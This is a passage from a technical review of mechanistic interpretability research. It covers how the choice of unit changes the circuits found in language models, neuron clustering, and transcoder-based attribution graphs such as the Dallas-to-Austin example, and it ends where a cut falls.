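Arithmetic may not have a circuit in the usual sense of a small subgraph. Nikankin and colleagues kept 3,200 neurons per operator in Llama-3 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark needed 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to solve 80% of the problems. Both sets are small fractions of the model's neurons, but they are large for a circuit. If many neurons each contribute a little, removing more of them will lower accuracy, and the choice of where to stop is arbitrary.

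A computation can have a short description even when no small subgraph performs it. The helix, for example, describes a number with nine values, however many neurons read and write them. On this view, a circuit is a set of variables, each tied to a subspace, and the steps that lead from one to the next. Such a description can predict the effect of changing a variable, as the patches between sums and months show. But it doesn't identify parts to repair or remove, and it can leave part of the mechanism unexplained, as with the missing products in GPT-J.

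Some computations may also have no short description at any level, because their accuracy comes from thousands of weak regularities with little in common. Researchers could then give at most a statistical summary, such as which types of neuron contribute and how much accuracy depends on each type.

The computation stage of a word problem seems to have at least a partly compact description, since several kinds of sum use the same few dimensions and neurons. Nobody has shown this for the abstraction stage, which may differ, but DAS could test it. One could learn a subspace for the operation around layer 14 of Llama-3 8B from stories that use one set of verbs, then check whether swapping the activations in that subspace still turns addition into subtraction in stories with different verbs.

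## How the choice of unit changes the circuit found

Anyone who looks for a circuit has to decide how fine its units and connections should be. This *granularity* involves four separate choices:

- The unit can be a layer, a component, a neuron or a learned feature.
- The search can select whole nodes or single edges. If it keeps every outgoing connection of a selected node, the circuit can look far more faithful than its selected edges alone.
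- One decision can cover a unit at every token position, or each position can count separately.
- The circuit can describe one prompt or a whole task. To describe a task, the researcher also has to combine many prompts, for example by averaging each unit's score or by counting the prompts in which the unit matters.

Suppose a model solves "Sam has 5 apples and buys 3" in the four steps below. The table uses invented details to show what a researcher would find under two sets of choices.

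| Step | Components, positions merged | Neurons, positions separate |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the numbers | MLP block 3 | One neuron at "5", one at "3" |
| Recognise addition | MLP block 3 | Two neurons at "buys" |
| Bring this to the last position | Two attention heads | Nothing, because heads contain no neurons |
| Compute 8 | MLP block 18 | Three neurons at the last position |

The first circuit has four nodes and the second has seven. The first shows MLP block 3 as a single node, although the block does two jobs at three positions. The second separates the jobs and leaves out the heads. Replacing "buys" with "eats" may leave the first circuit unchanged, while the second could lose both neurons for addition and all three that produce 8.

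### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this trade-off in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. They used six tasks:

- two-digit addition ("Compute: 47 + 63 =")
- Boolean logic ("Evaluate: true and (false or true) =")
- the two-name IOI task
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt
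- easy and hard multiple-choice science questions, from the ARC Easy and ARC Challenge benchmarks.

For each task, they scored every unit on each of 1,000 examples, once with EAP-IG and once with RelP. In their main analysis, the top 10% of units for example $i$ formed its circuit $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ contained the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this with components as units and again with MLP neurons.

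A circuit is *consistent* if the same units recur across examples of the task. Li and Subramani measure this as

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|},$$

the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit.

A circuit is *specific* if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ when the researchers set the units in task $B$'s circuit to zero. With six tasks, the *specificity gap* for task $A$ is

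$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

If a model's score on addition drops 60 points when the addition circuit is removed, and an average of 55 points when each of the other circuits is removed instead, the gap is 5 points.

They also compared the circuits' contents, using the *Jaccard index*:

$$J(S^A, S^B) = \frac{|S^A \cap S^B|}{|S^A \cup S^B|}.$$

If two circuits have 20 units each and share 14, they contain 20 + 20 − 14 = 26 distinct units in total. Their Jaccard index, the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units, is 14/26 = 0.54, although each circuit shares 70% of its units with the other.

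The table gives the main results. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when the task circuit is removed than when a random set of units is removed, divided by the model's normal accuracy.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
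| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Component circuits are consistent but barely specific, so Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is particular to a task. They also conclude that neurons are too fine to describe the task in general, because neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern of consistency and specificity.

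### Whether components are too coarse

The component circuits in this study are large. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 70 components. For addition, EAP-IG selected an average of 42 heads and all 28 MLP blocks, and those blocks contain every neuron in the model. With the same model, task and scoring method, the neuron-level task circuit contains about 916 of the model's 229,376 neurons, or 0.4%.

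Removing every MLP block would ruin almost any task, so a circuit that contains them all is unlikely to be specific to one task. The problem is even clearer in Gemma 2 2B, whose addition circuit consists of 24 of its 26 MLP blocks and no heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least about 0.85. High overlap between tasks is therefore nearly unavoidable once MLP blocks outrank heads. They probably outrank heads partly because each block combines the output of 9,216 neurons.

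This also weakens the measure of necessity. The random set should contain the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, but only two MLP blocks remain outside Gemma's addition circuit, too few to form such a set.

Smaller circuits can be more specific. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. The circuit that Hong and colleagues found for logic problems is also much smaller than the circuits here, with only 13 heads, or about 2% of the total. The study is strong evidence that whole MLP blocks are too coarse a unit, but weaker evidence that heads are.

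In the two Gemma models, RelP selected far more heads than EAP-IG did, and its circuits were somewhat specific, with gaps of about 13 points. Heads made up at least as large a share of RelP's circuits in the Llama and Qwen models, but the gaps there were close to zero, so including many heads doesn't reliably make a circuit specific. Park and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since removing the heads of a general-knowledge circuit destroyed a small model's ability to solve maths problems.

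Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks share from those that belong to only one, counting only components that appeared in the circuit for every example. Removing the shared components caused the largest drop on every task except addition. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Removing the components exclusive to any other task usually hurt performance on different tasks at least as much as on that task.

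### Shared machinery

A unit can be important for a task without being specific to it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) belonged to all six task circuits. Li and Subramani examined what the heads attend to from the last position, using 16 prompts per task.

One head puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text. Heads often attend there when they have nothing useful to retrieve, which is called an *attention sink*. Another head puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, and in three of the tasks it favours the digits, truth values or names needed for the task. The third divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and in multiple-choice prompts it favours the answer labels.

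The second head seems to retrieve relevant information whatever the task, which would explain why so many circuits include it. However, this only describes attention patterns. Li and Subramani did not work out what the heads pass on, or what the 14 MLP blocks do.

Such general-purpose parts still belong in an explanation of how the model solves a problem. Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that the computation stage uses the same neurons for apples, months and plain sums. If so, those neurons are not specific to word problems, but a researcher studying word problems would still want to find them. A specificity gap therefore depends on the comparison tasks. An addition circuit might look specific when compared with science questions but not when compared with sums of months.

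A low gap is a bigger problem for someone who wants to change one behaviour, because removing a shared component to stop a model from adding could also stop it from answering science questions.

### Whether neurons are too fine

The low reuse of neurons depends partly on the cut-off. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% is about 23,000 neurons per example, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject–verb agreement in a larger model. If most of the 23,000 hardly matter, small differences between prompts will change which neurons are in the top 10%.

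The size of the task circuit limits how high reuse can be. For addition, the 916 recurring neurons can make up at most 4% of a 23,000-neuron circuit. Keeping only the top 1% of neurons lowers the recurring count to about 304 and each example's circuit to about 2,300, so the limit rises to 13%. Most neurons still differ from one example to the next, but those near the top of the ranking appear to recur more often.

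Removing the few neurons that recur across examples substantially hurts performance on most tasks, even though they are a small part of each example's circuit. So neurons are not always too fine a unit to reveal something common to a task.

The main exception is IOI, where removing the neuron circuit did not change accuracy. Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task was made up entirely of attention heads, which the neuron-level search could not select. The two levels in this study therefore differ in which parts of the model they cover and in how fine they are.

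Circuits should vary somewhat between examples. If a model adds with a bag of heuristics, a neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 should be in the circuit for 90 + 75 but not for 20 + 15. The model then uses the same kind of mechanism for both sums, but with different neurons.

High reuse does not prove a mechanism either. Li and Subramani tracked the component circuits of OLMo-2-1B, a model with public training checkpoints. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion training tokens and then declined. At the peak, the model was still close to guessing on most of the tasks, so its circuits were consistent before it could do the tasks they were supposed to explain.

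### Features as a middle level

Learned features are an obvious candidate for a level between components and neurons. Li and Subramani tested such features in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent activations with a few items from a large learned dictionary. The table compares the three kinds of unit under EAP-IG.

| Measure | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
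| Reuse | 91–100%, by task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as % of normal accuracy | −0.2 | 29.7 | 28.3 |
| Average units in a task circuit | About 23 | 2,242 | 226 |

Feature circuits are about as specific as neuron circuits and use a tenth of the units, but they are only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency comes from addition, where reuse rises from 4% to 41%. The comparison also favours features a little, because the researchers selected the top 10% from only the features that differed between the clean and corrupted prompts. This left roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features per example, compared with about 24,000 neurons. A dictionary four times as large did not raise reuse.

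The IOI results show why a circuit for a whole task can miss features the model needs to answer correctly. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 features common to at least half of the examples, the model still got every answer right. When they instead removed each example's own top features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They infer that the common features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary with the names in the example.

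The same could happen with word problems. Features for "a question about quantities" might recur in every example, while those for particular verbs and numbers vary. A researcher who kept only the recurring features would have a stable circuit that leaves out the arithmetic operation.

### One task or several

Low consistency may also mean that the model uses several mechanisms for one task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks according to how many digits, from one to eight, each of the two numbers had. For each subtask, Sun scored every edge in Gemma-2-2B by how much ablating it changed performance. Sun treated two subtasks as equivalent if their edge rankings correlated above a chosen threshold.

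At a threshold of 0.6, the 64 subtasks fell into about five families: numbers of equal length, numbers whose lengths differed by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a single-digit second number. At 0.4, all the subtasks formed one family. As the threshold approached 1, each subtask became its own family.

So whether the model has one, five or 64 addition circuits depends on how similar two circuits have to be to count as the same. The differences seem to matter for performance, because putting the longer number second instead of first could change accuracy by more than 20 points. But digit length can't explain the low reuse that Li and Subramani found for addition, since all their sums used two-digit numbers.

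The circuit found for a task can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Makou and colleagues describe earlier work that found a separate IOI circuit for each prompt, and these circuits grouped into families by sentence template. A name mover head could play the same general role across templates but carry different internal signals. In that case, a list of components would not show the difference.

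### When scoring methods disagree

EAP-IG and RelP often select different units for the same task. Li and Subramani found an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 between the two methods' component circuits and 0.16 between their neuron circuits. Changing the task altered the component circuits less than changing the scoring method did, since the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.23 means sharing about 37% of the units, and 0.56 means about 72%.

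The high overlap between tasks comes partly from the MLP blocks that EAP-IG favours. But the methods also give different results for neurons, so the balance between heads and MLP blocks can't fully explain the disagreement. The results may also differ because the methods test different conditions. EAP-IG averages gradients along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one, while the researchers applied RelP at the corrupted input, which estimates the effect of restoring a clean activation there. When several units can do the same job, a unit's score can depend heavily on which of the others are already doing it.

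Makou and colleagues found a similar problem with edges. The circuits found by EAP-IG and ACDC overlapped only partly, with Jaccard indices between 0.28 and 0.60, but both methods led to the conclusion that circuits for rare and common tokens do much the same thing. Li and Subramani's broad contrast between components and neurons also holds when the method changes. Claims about what kind of circuit a model has can therefore be more reliable than claims about which units are in it.

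### Grouping neurons

If different neurons do the same job in different examples, grouping them might give a circuit that is both consistent and specific. Researchers call such groups *supernodes* and have usually made them by hand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the process:

1. Use RelP to find the important neurons on each prompt and the connections between them.
2. For each neuron, record how much each input token contributes to its activation $m$, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output token. If $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$ and $y_j$ is the logit of output token $j$, these contributions are

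$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}.$$

3. On each prompt where two neurons both appear, calculate the cosine similarity $a$ between their input contributions and $b$ between their output contributions. Replace negative values with 0 and combine the two as

$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

with $s = 0$ if both are 0.

4. Average $s$ over those prompts, and sort the neurons into a chosen number of clusters so that similar neurons tend to fall together.
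5. Have language models describe each cluster and test how well the descriptions predict its contributions.

For example, input and output similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a score of 0.72. If the neurons respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions, $b$ is negative and the score is 0. The score therefore separates neurons that promote "Austin" from those that suppress it.

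The method worked well on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster associated with naming capitals made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off a cluster for Dallas and Texas reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. These effects match the two steps of the reasoning, which are identifying the state and naming its capital.

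Addition did not divide as cleanly into separate parts. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons from 10,000 sums into 256 clusters and examined 18 + 24. Some clusters had recognisable roles, such as favouring even sums. Switching off one such cluster raised the probability of 41 to 2.8% and of 43 to 1.5%, as expected if the model had lost some information about whether the sum was even. But 42 remained the most likely answer whichever cluster they switched off or doubled, which is consistent with a bag of heuristics.

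The clusters are not well separated. Arora and colleagues report a *silhouette score*, which measures how much closer neurons are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. A score of 1 means clear separation, and 0 means the neurons lie near a boundary between clusters. For the questions about capitals, the score was 0.19 with 64 clusters and 0.07 with 16. The clusters can still be useful for interventions, but there may be many other reasonable ways to divide the neurons.

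A language model can also group units from their descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini to do this, which costs 3–6 cents for a graph with about 80 nodes. The paper reports that, on questions about capitals, the method recovered a group for the intermediate state, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts. This suggests that groups can be more consistent than individual neurons, at least when the intermediate step is that easy to name. The operation in a word problem may be harder to recognise from descriptions of separate neurons.

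ADAG has particular trouble grouping neurons that substitute for one another. If two neurons have the same function but never appear in the same prompt's circuit, their similarity is 0 by definition, so they can be clustered together only through other neurons that resemble both. Yet these are the neurons researchers most need to group to make circuits consistent across examples.

The researcher also has to choose the number of clusters, which brings back the problem of granularity. The units are still single neurons if each neuron gets its own cluster, and they are whole MLP blocks if there is one cluster per layer. Arora and colleagues did not measure reuse or specificity gaps for their clusters, so it is unclear whether any number in between would give both reuse and specificity.

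## Tracing reasoning steps through learned features

Instead of studying clusters of the model's own neurons, researchers can train a second network whose units are easier to interpret, then follow the computation through those units. They have used this approach to trace how a model gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. But they are tracing the second network, so they have to check each step against the original model.

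### Learning a dictionary

A *sparse autoencoder* takes an activation vector $x$, often from the residual stream, and rewrites it using a few items from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b.$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

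$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy of $x$, and the second penalises active features. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more features than $x$ has dimensions could produce the same vector in infinitely many ways, most of them using many features at once.

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions becomes a small sparse autoencoder if the three directions serve as both encoder and decoder, with no offsets. It copies the vector for a single feature exactly, but when two features are active, the copy is half as long as the original.

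A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains, not how the model computed it. Between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next lies an MLP block, and its nonlinearity makes the effect of each feature depend on all the others. A *transcoder* avoids this problem by imitating the block itself. It reads the block's input $h$ and predicts the block's output:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

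with the training objective

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

This has the same form as an ordinary MLP block, but it is much wider and few of its units are active at once.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

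$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a value above a threshold unchanged and replaces anything lower with 0. Training covers all layers together and minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|w_i^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

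where $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output, $c$ is a constant, and $w_i^{\ell}$ is the list of all the feature's output vectors joined end to end. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their strengths.

Circuits are shorter when features can write to several layers. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in layer 1. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest dictionary had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

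### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build the attribution graph for a prompt as follows:

1. Replace every MLP block with the transcoder's prediction of its output. In an 18-layer test model, this *replacement model* chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test left out easy tokens, which the original predicted with at least 80% confidence.
2. Run the original model on the chosen prompt and save its attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream. Treat them as constants from here on.
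3. At each layer and token, add an *error term* equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. The replacement model now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
4. Draw a node for each token embedding, active feature, error term and likely output token. An error term has no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains it.
5. Calculate the weight of each edge.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
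7. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles into supernodes.
8. Change the features' activity in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The error terms guarantee an exact match after step 3, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Evidence about the original model has to come from step 8.

The weight of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

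$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^\top J_{\ell}\, e_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector of input weights of $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ combines every path from layer $\ell$ to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

To compute one edge, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions. A "Texas" feature reads the stream at layer 10 and has an activation of 2. A "say Austin" feature reads the stream at the same token in layer 12, with input weights (1, 0.5). The other numbers are invented too:

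| Layer | What the Texas feature writes | Does it reach "say Austin"? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.3, 0.1) | Yes |
| 11 | (0.2, 0) | Yes |
| 12 | (0.1, 0.4) | No, it arrives too late |

The two vectors that arrive in time add up to (0.5, 0.1). The inner product of this sum with the input weights is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the edge weight is 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 if we ignore attention and rescaling. If the Texas feature were at an earlier token, an attention head would have to carry its output across. A layer-12 head that put 0.6 of its attention on that token and halved the vectors it copied would reduce the edge weight to 1.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.33.

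A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose the "say Austin" feature receives 1.1 from the Texas feature, 0.9 from a "say a capital" feature, and −0.3 from an error term. Its total input is 1.1 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.7, so with a threshold of 1, it is active. Researchers can test the prediction that without the Texas feature, it would receive only 0.6 and switch off.

For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The Texas feature then supplies 1.1 / 2.3 = 0.48 of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the output token, the Texas feature has an influence of 0.24 along this path. When the matrix $A$ holds all the rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

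$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group features by hand. The final diagram therefore depends partly on their judgement.

### From Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

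*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to an unfinished sentence that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Austin". The graph shows the model working in two steps rather than simply recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features then activate features that promote "Austin". The paper also reports signs of a shortcut that works alongside this two-step route.

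The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" directly led the model to give answers that were not capitals.

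The swap between states is the most informative test:

1. Build a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and find the features for California.
2. Return to the Dallas prompt and suppress the Texas features.
3. Activate the California features in their place.

The model answered "Sacramento". As in Cheng and colleagues' patches between word problems, the intervention produced a specific wrong answer. If the Texas features were only a by-product of reading "Dallas", replacing them should not have changed the answer to another state's capital. Other swaps worked too, though places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

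Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before they measured the effects, which makes it harder to tailor the interpretation to the results. But some effects on the features are not independent tests, because the interventions hold activations fixed over a range of layers, and direct effects within that range must match the graph. The researchers therefore put most weight on the model's final answers.

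### The same question in Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the case study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using MLP neurons as units. They ranked the neurons with RelP and kept those whose scores were at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens. After they excluded 12 neurons by hand, 257 remained. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

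| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word "state"; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases containing "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un", among others |

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Five groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state, but steering the "state" group left "Austin" as the top answer.

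The experiment does not distinguish between several possible explanations for this exception. The model may not need the word "state", since a question about the capital of "the place containing Dallas" would probably have the same answer. The six chosen neurons may also be too small a part of whatever represents "state", or other neurons may compensate.

The agreement between the studies is good evidence that the Texas step is not an artefact of the transcoder, because the neurons belong to the original model and changing the Texas units in both models changed which state's capital the model gave. The agreement is weaker evidence that the two models have the same circuit. Arora and colleagues chose their 23 neurons already knowing Lindsey and colleagues' six categories, and a question about a Texan city is likely to activate some neurons for Texas, cities and capitals whatever the mechanism.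 The other 234 neurons are not in the diagram. Arora and colleagues' automatic clusters, described earlier, depend less on hand-picking.

The studies also bear on whether learned features are worth training. Ameisen and colleagues found their features more interpretable than neurons, but they had set the neurons' weaker activations to zero for the comparison. Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the obvious comparison, applying the same tracing method to unmodified neurons.

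### Replications on open models

Anthropic's collaborators released their tracing software, and other groups have since trained transcoders for open models. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes how to build and test graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Its examples include the Dallas question, apparently in Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing the "capital" step made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" step made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". The two-step pattern therefore appears in at least three models, though always on nearly the same question.

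A task with a known mechanism is a harder test because researchers can check the graph against that mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisits the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found neurons that respond to the starting year, suppressing earlier years and promoting later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

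Many influential features were active just before large numbers in ordinary text, and one responded to a later date in Roman numerals. But their effects did not match those of the neurons. The most influential feature promoted high years whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and mainly promoted years from 10 to about 30. A group of such features might still compare the years correctly, with each covering part of the range. Even so, Goodfire's breakdown of the computation differed from the one in the neurons. Because the researchers selected all the features from a single prompt, they may also have missed features that handle other years.

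### How much a graph explains

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. They defend the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist. This is reasonable for the Dallas result, because one successful swap shows that the model can use an intermediate state, but it doesn't show how often models reason this way. In a study of rhyming poems, the same team found features for planned words in about half of the poems. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had missed the plan.

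One reason tracing can fail is the transcoder's reconstruction error, which was about 22% (normalised) for the largest version used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sometimes this error includes the computation researchers want to trace. When a prompt asked for malicious software in scrambled capitals and misspelt words, almost every node at those words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

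The graph at least shows these gaps, which some methods omit without any indication. Larger dictionaries shrink them, with diminishing returns. The graph also leaves out inactive features, and error terms do not reveal this gap. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known names suppress a group of "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why those features are *inactive*. Researchers can find them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", but only if they think of making the comparison.

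### Why an attention head looks where it does

Freezing attention leaves out a more basic part of the computation, namely how the model selects where to attend. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original kind of graph shows that the final "Sally" comes from the earlier one, but not why the model copied that word instead of another. This omission would be serious for the abstraction stage, because the heads that Yang and colleagues found work by matching tokens and selecting where to attend.

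In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream at the position looking for information and the position it might attend to. If each is a sum of features, with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, the score contains one term for each pair:

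$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j.$$

The largest terms show which features matched, and other terms cover offsets and errors. To find which heads matter for a given edge, the researchers also calculate each head's share of it by combining the head's attention weight with the effect of the vector it copies.

In the Sally example, the heads attend to "Sally" partly because a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature is active there. Removing this feature from what those heads could match made the model predict generic names for aunts instead. For multiple-choice questions, some heads match on a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing that feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one switched the model's choice to the wrong option.

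A model can judge an arithmetic answer without calculating it. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model says yes, but Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that it first computed 23 and then compared the two numbers. At "23", features for numbers spaced five apart match the "5" earlier in the prompt. This match increases the attention of heads that respond to agreement and reduces that of heads that respond to conflict. The same heads help the model judge whether a banana is yellow, and redirecting them in that case changed the answer from yes to no. Correct answers alone could easily lead a researcher to assume that the model had done the sum.

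The extension has drawbacks. Transcoder features several layers apart can interact through an enormous number of routes between heads, so Kamath and colleagues switched to sparse autoencoders at every layer. As a result, their edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear, and keeping those edges linear was the main reason for using transcoders. The method also explains a head's score at one position but doesn't automatically explain why that position scored higher than the others. In the multiple-choice example, error terms hid how the model determined which answer was correct. The more recent *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* still describes tools for explaining attention as lacking.

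### Features that split or leave gaps

A dictionary may also divide the computation at an unhelpful level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the contexts, a problem called *feature splitting*, and larger dictionaries had narrower features. In the related problem of *feature absorption*, a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. For example, a feature for cities in the United States may stay inactive for New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features.

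Splitting would help explain why Li and Subramani found that feature circuits varied so much between examples of one task. It could also hide an abstraction stage. A dictionary with separate features for "take away by eating" and "take away by selling" may have no single feature for subtraction, even when the model represents one.

The usual remedy is to group such features by hand, as in the Dallas graph. Newer dictionaries allow broad and narrow features to coexist, and other methods look for features of features, but neither approach settles which level suits a particular question. The labels given to features are also uncertain. Ameisen and colleagues looked at examples of ordinary text and took one feature to represent sums ending in 5. They had to test it on every two-digit addition to discover that it responded to numbers ending in 6 and 9. Such a complete check is rarely possible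 for the features of a word problem.

### When the imitation works differently

A transcoder can predict an MLP block's output accurately and still compute it in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that replaces each input by its absolute value:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each of the network's outputs depends on only one input value. A transcoder trained on varied data learned this. Olah then repeated one input vector in the data, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that activated on this vector and produced its whole output at once, although the network had no such mechanism. The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it uses one active feature, while the real computation needs three.

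The difference matters when the input changes. Suppose the memorised feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes the result to all three outputs. For (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which matches the network. For (0.9, 1, 1) the network gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

A possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the block's outputs and how those outputs change with its inputs. In Olah's example, this removed the memorised feature but slightly distorted some others. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where superposition would blur these rates of change.

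Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in another way, by skipping steps. In February 2026, researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute

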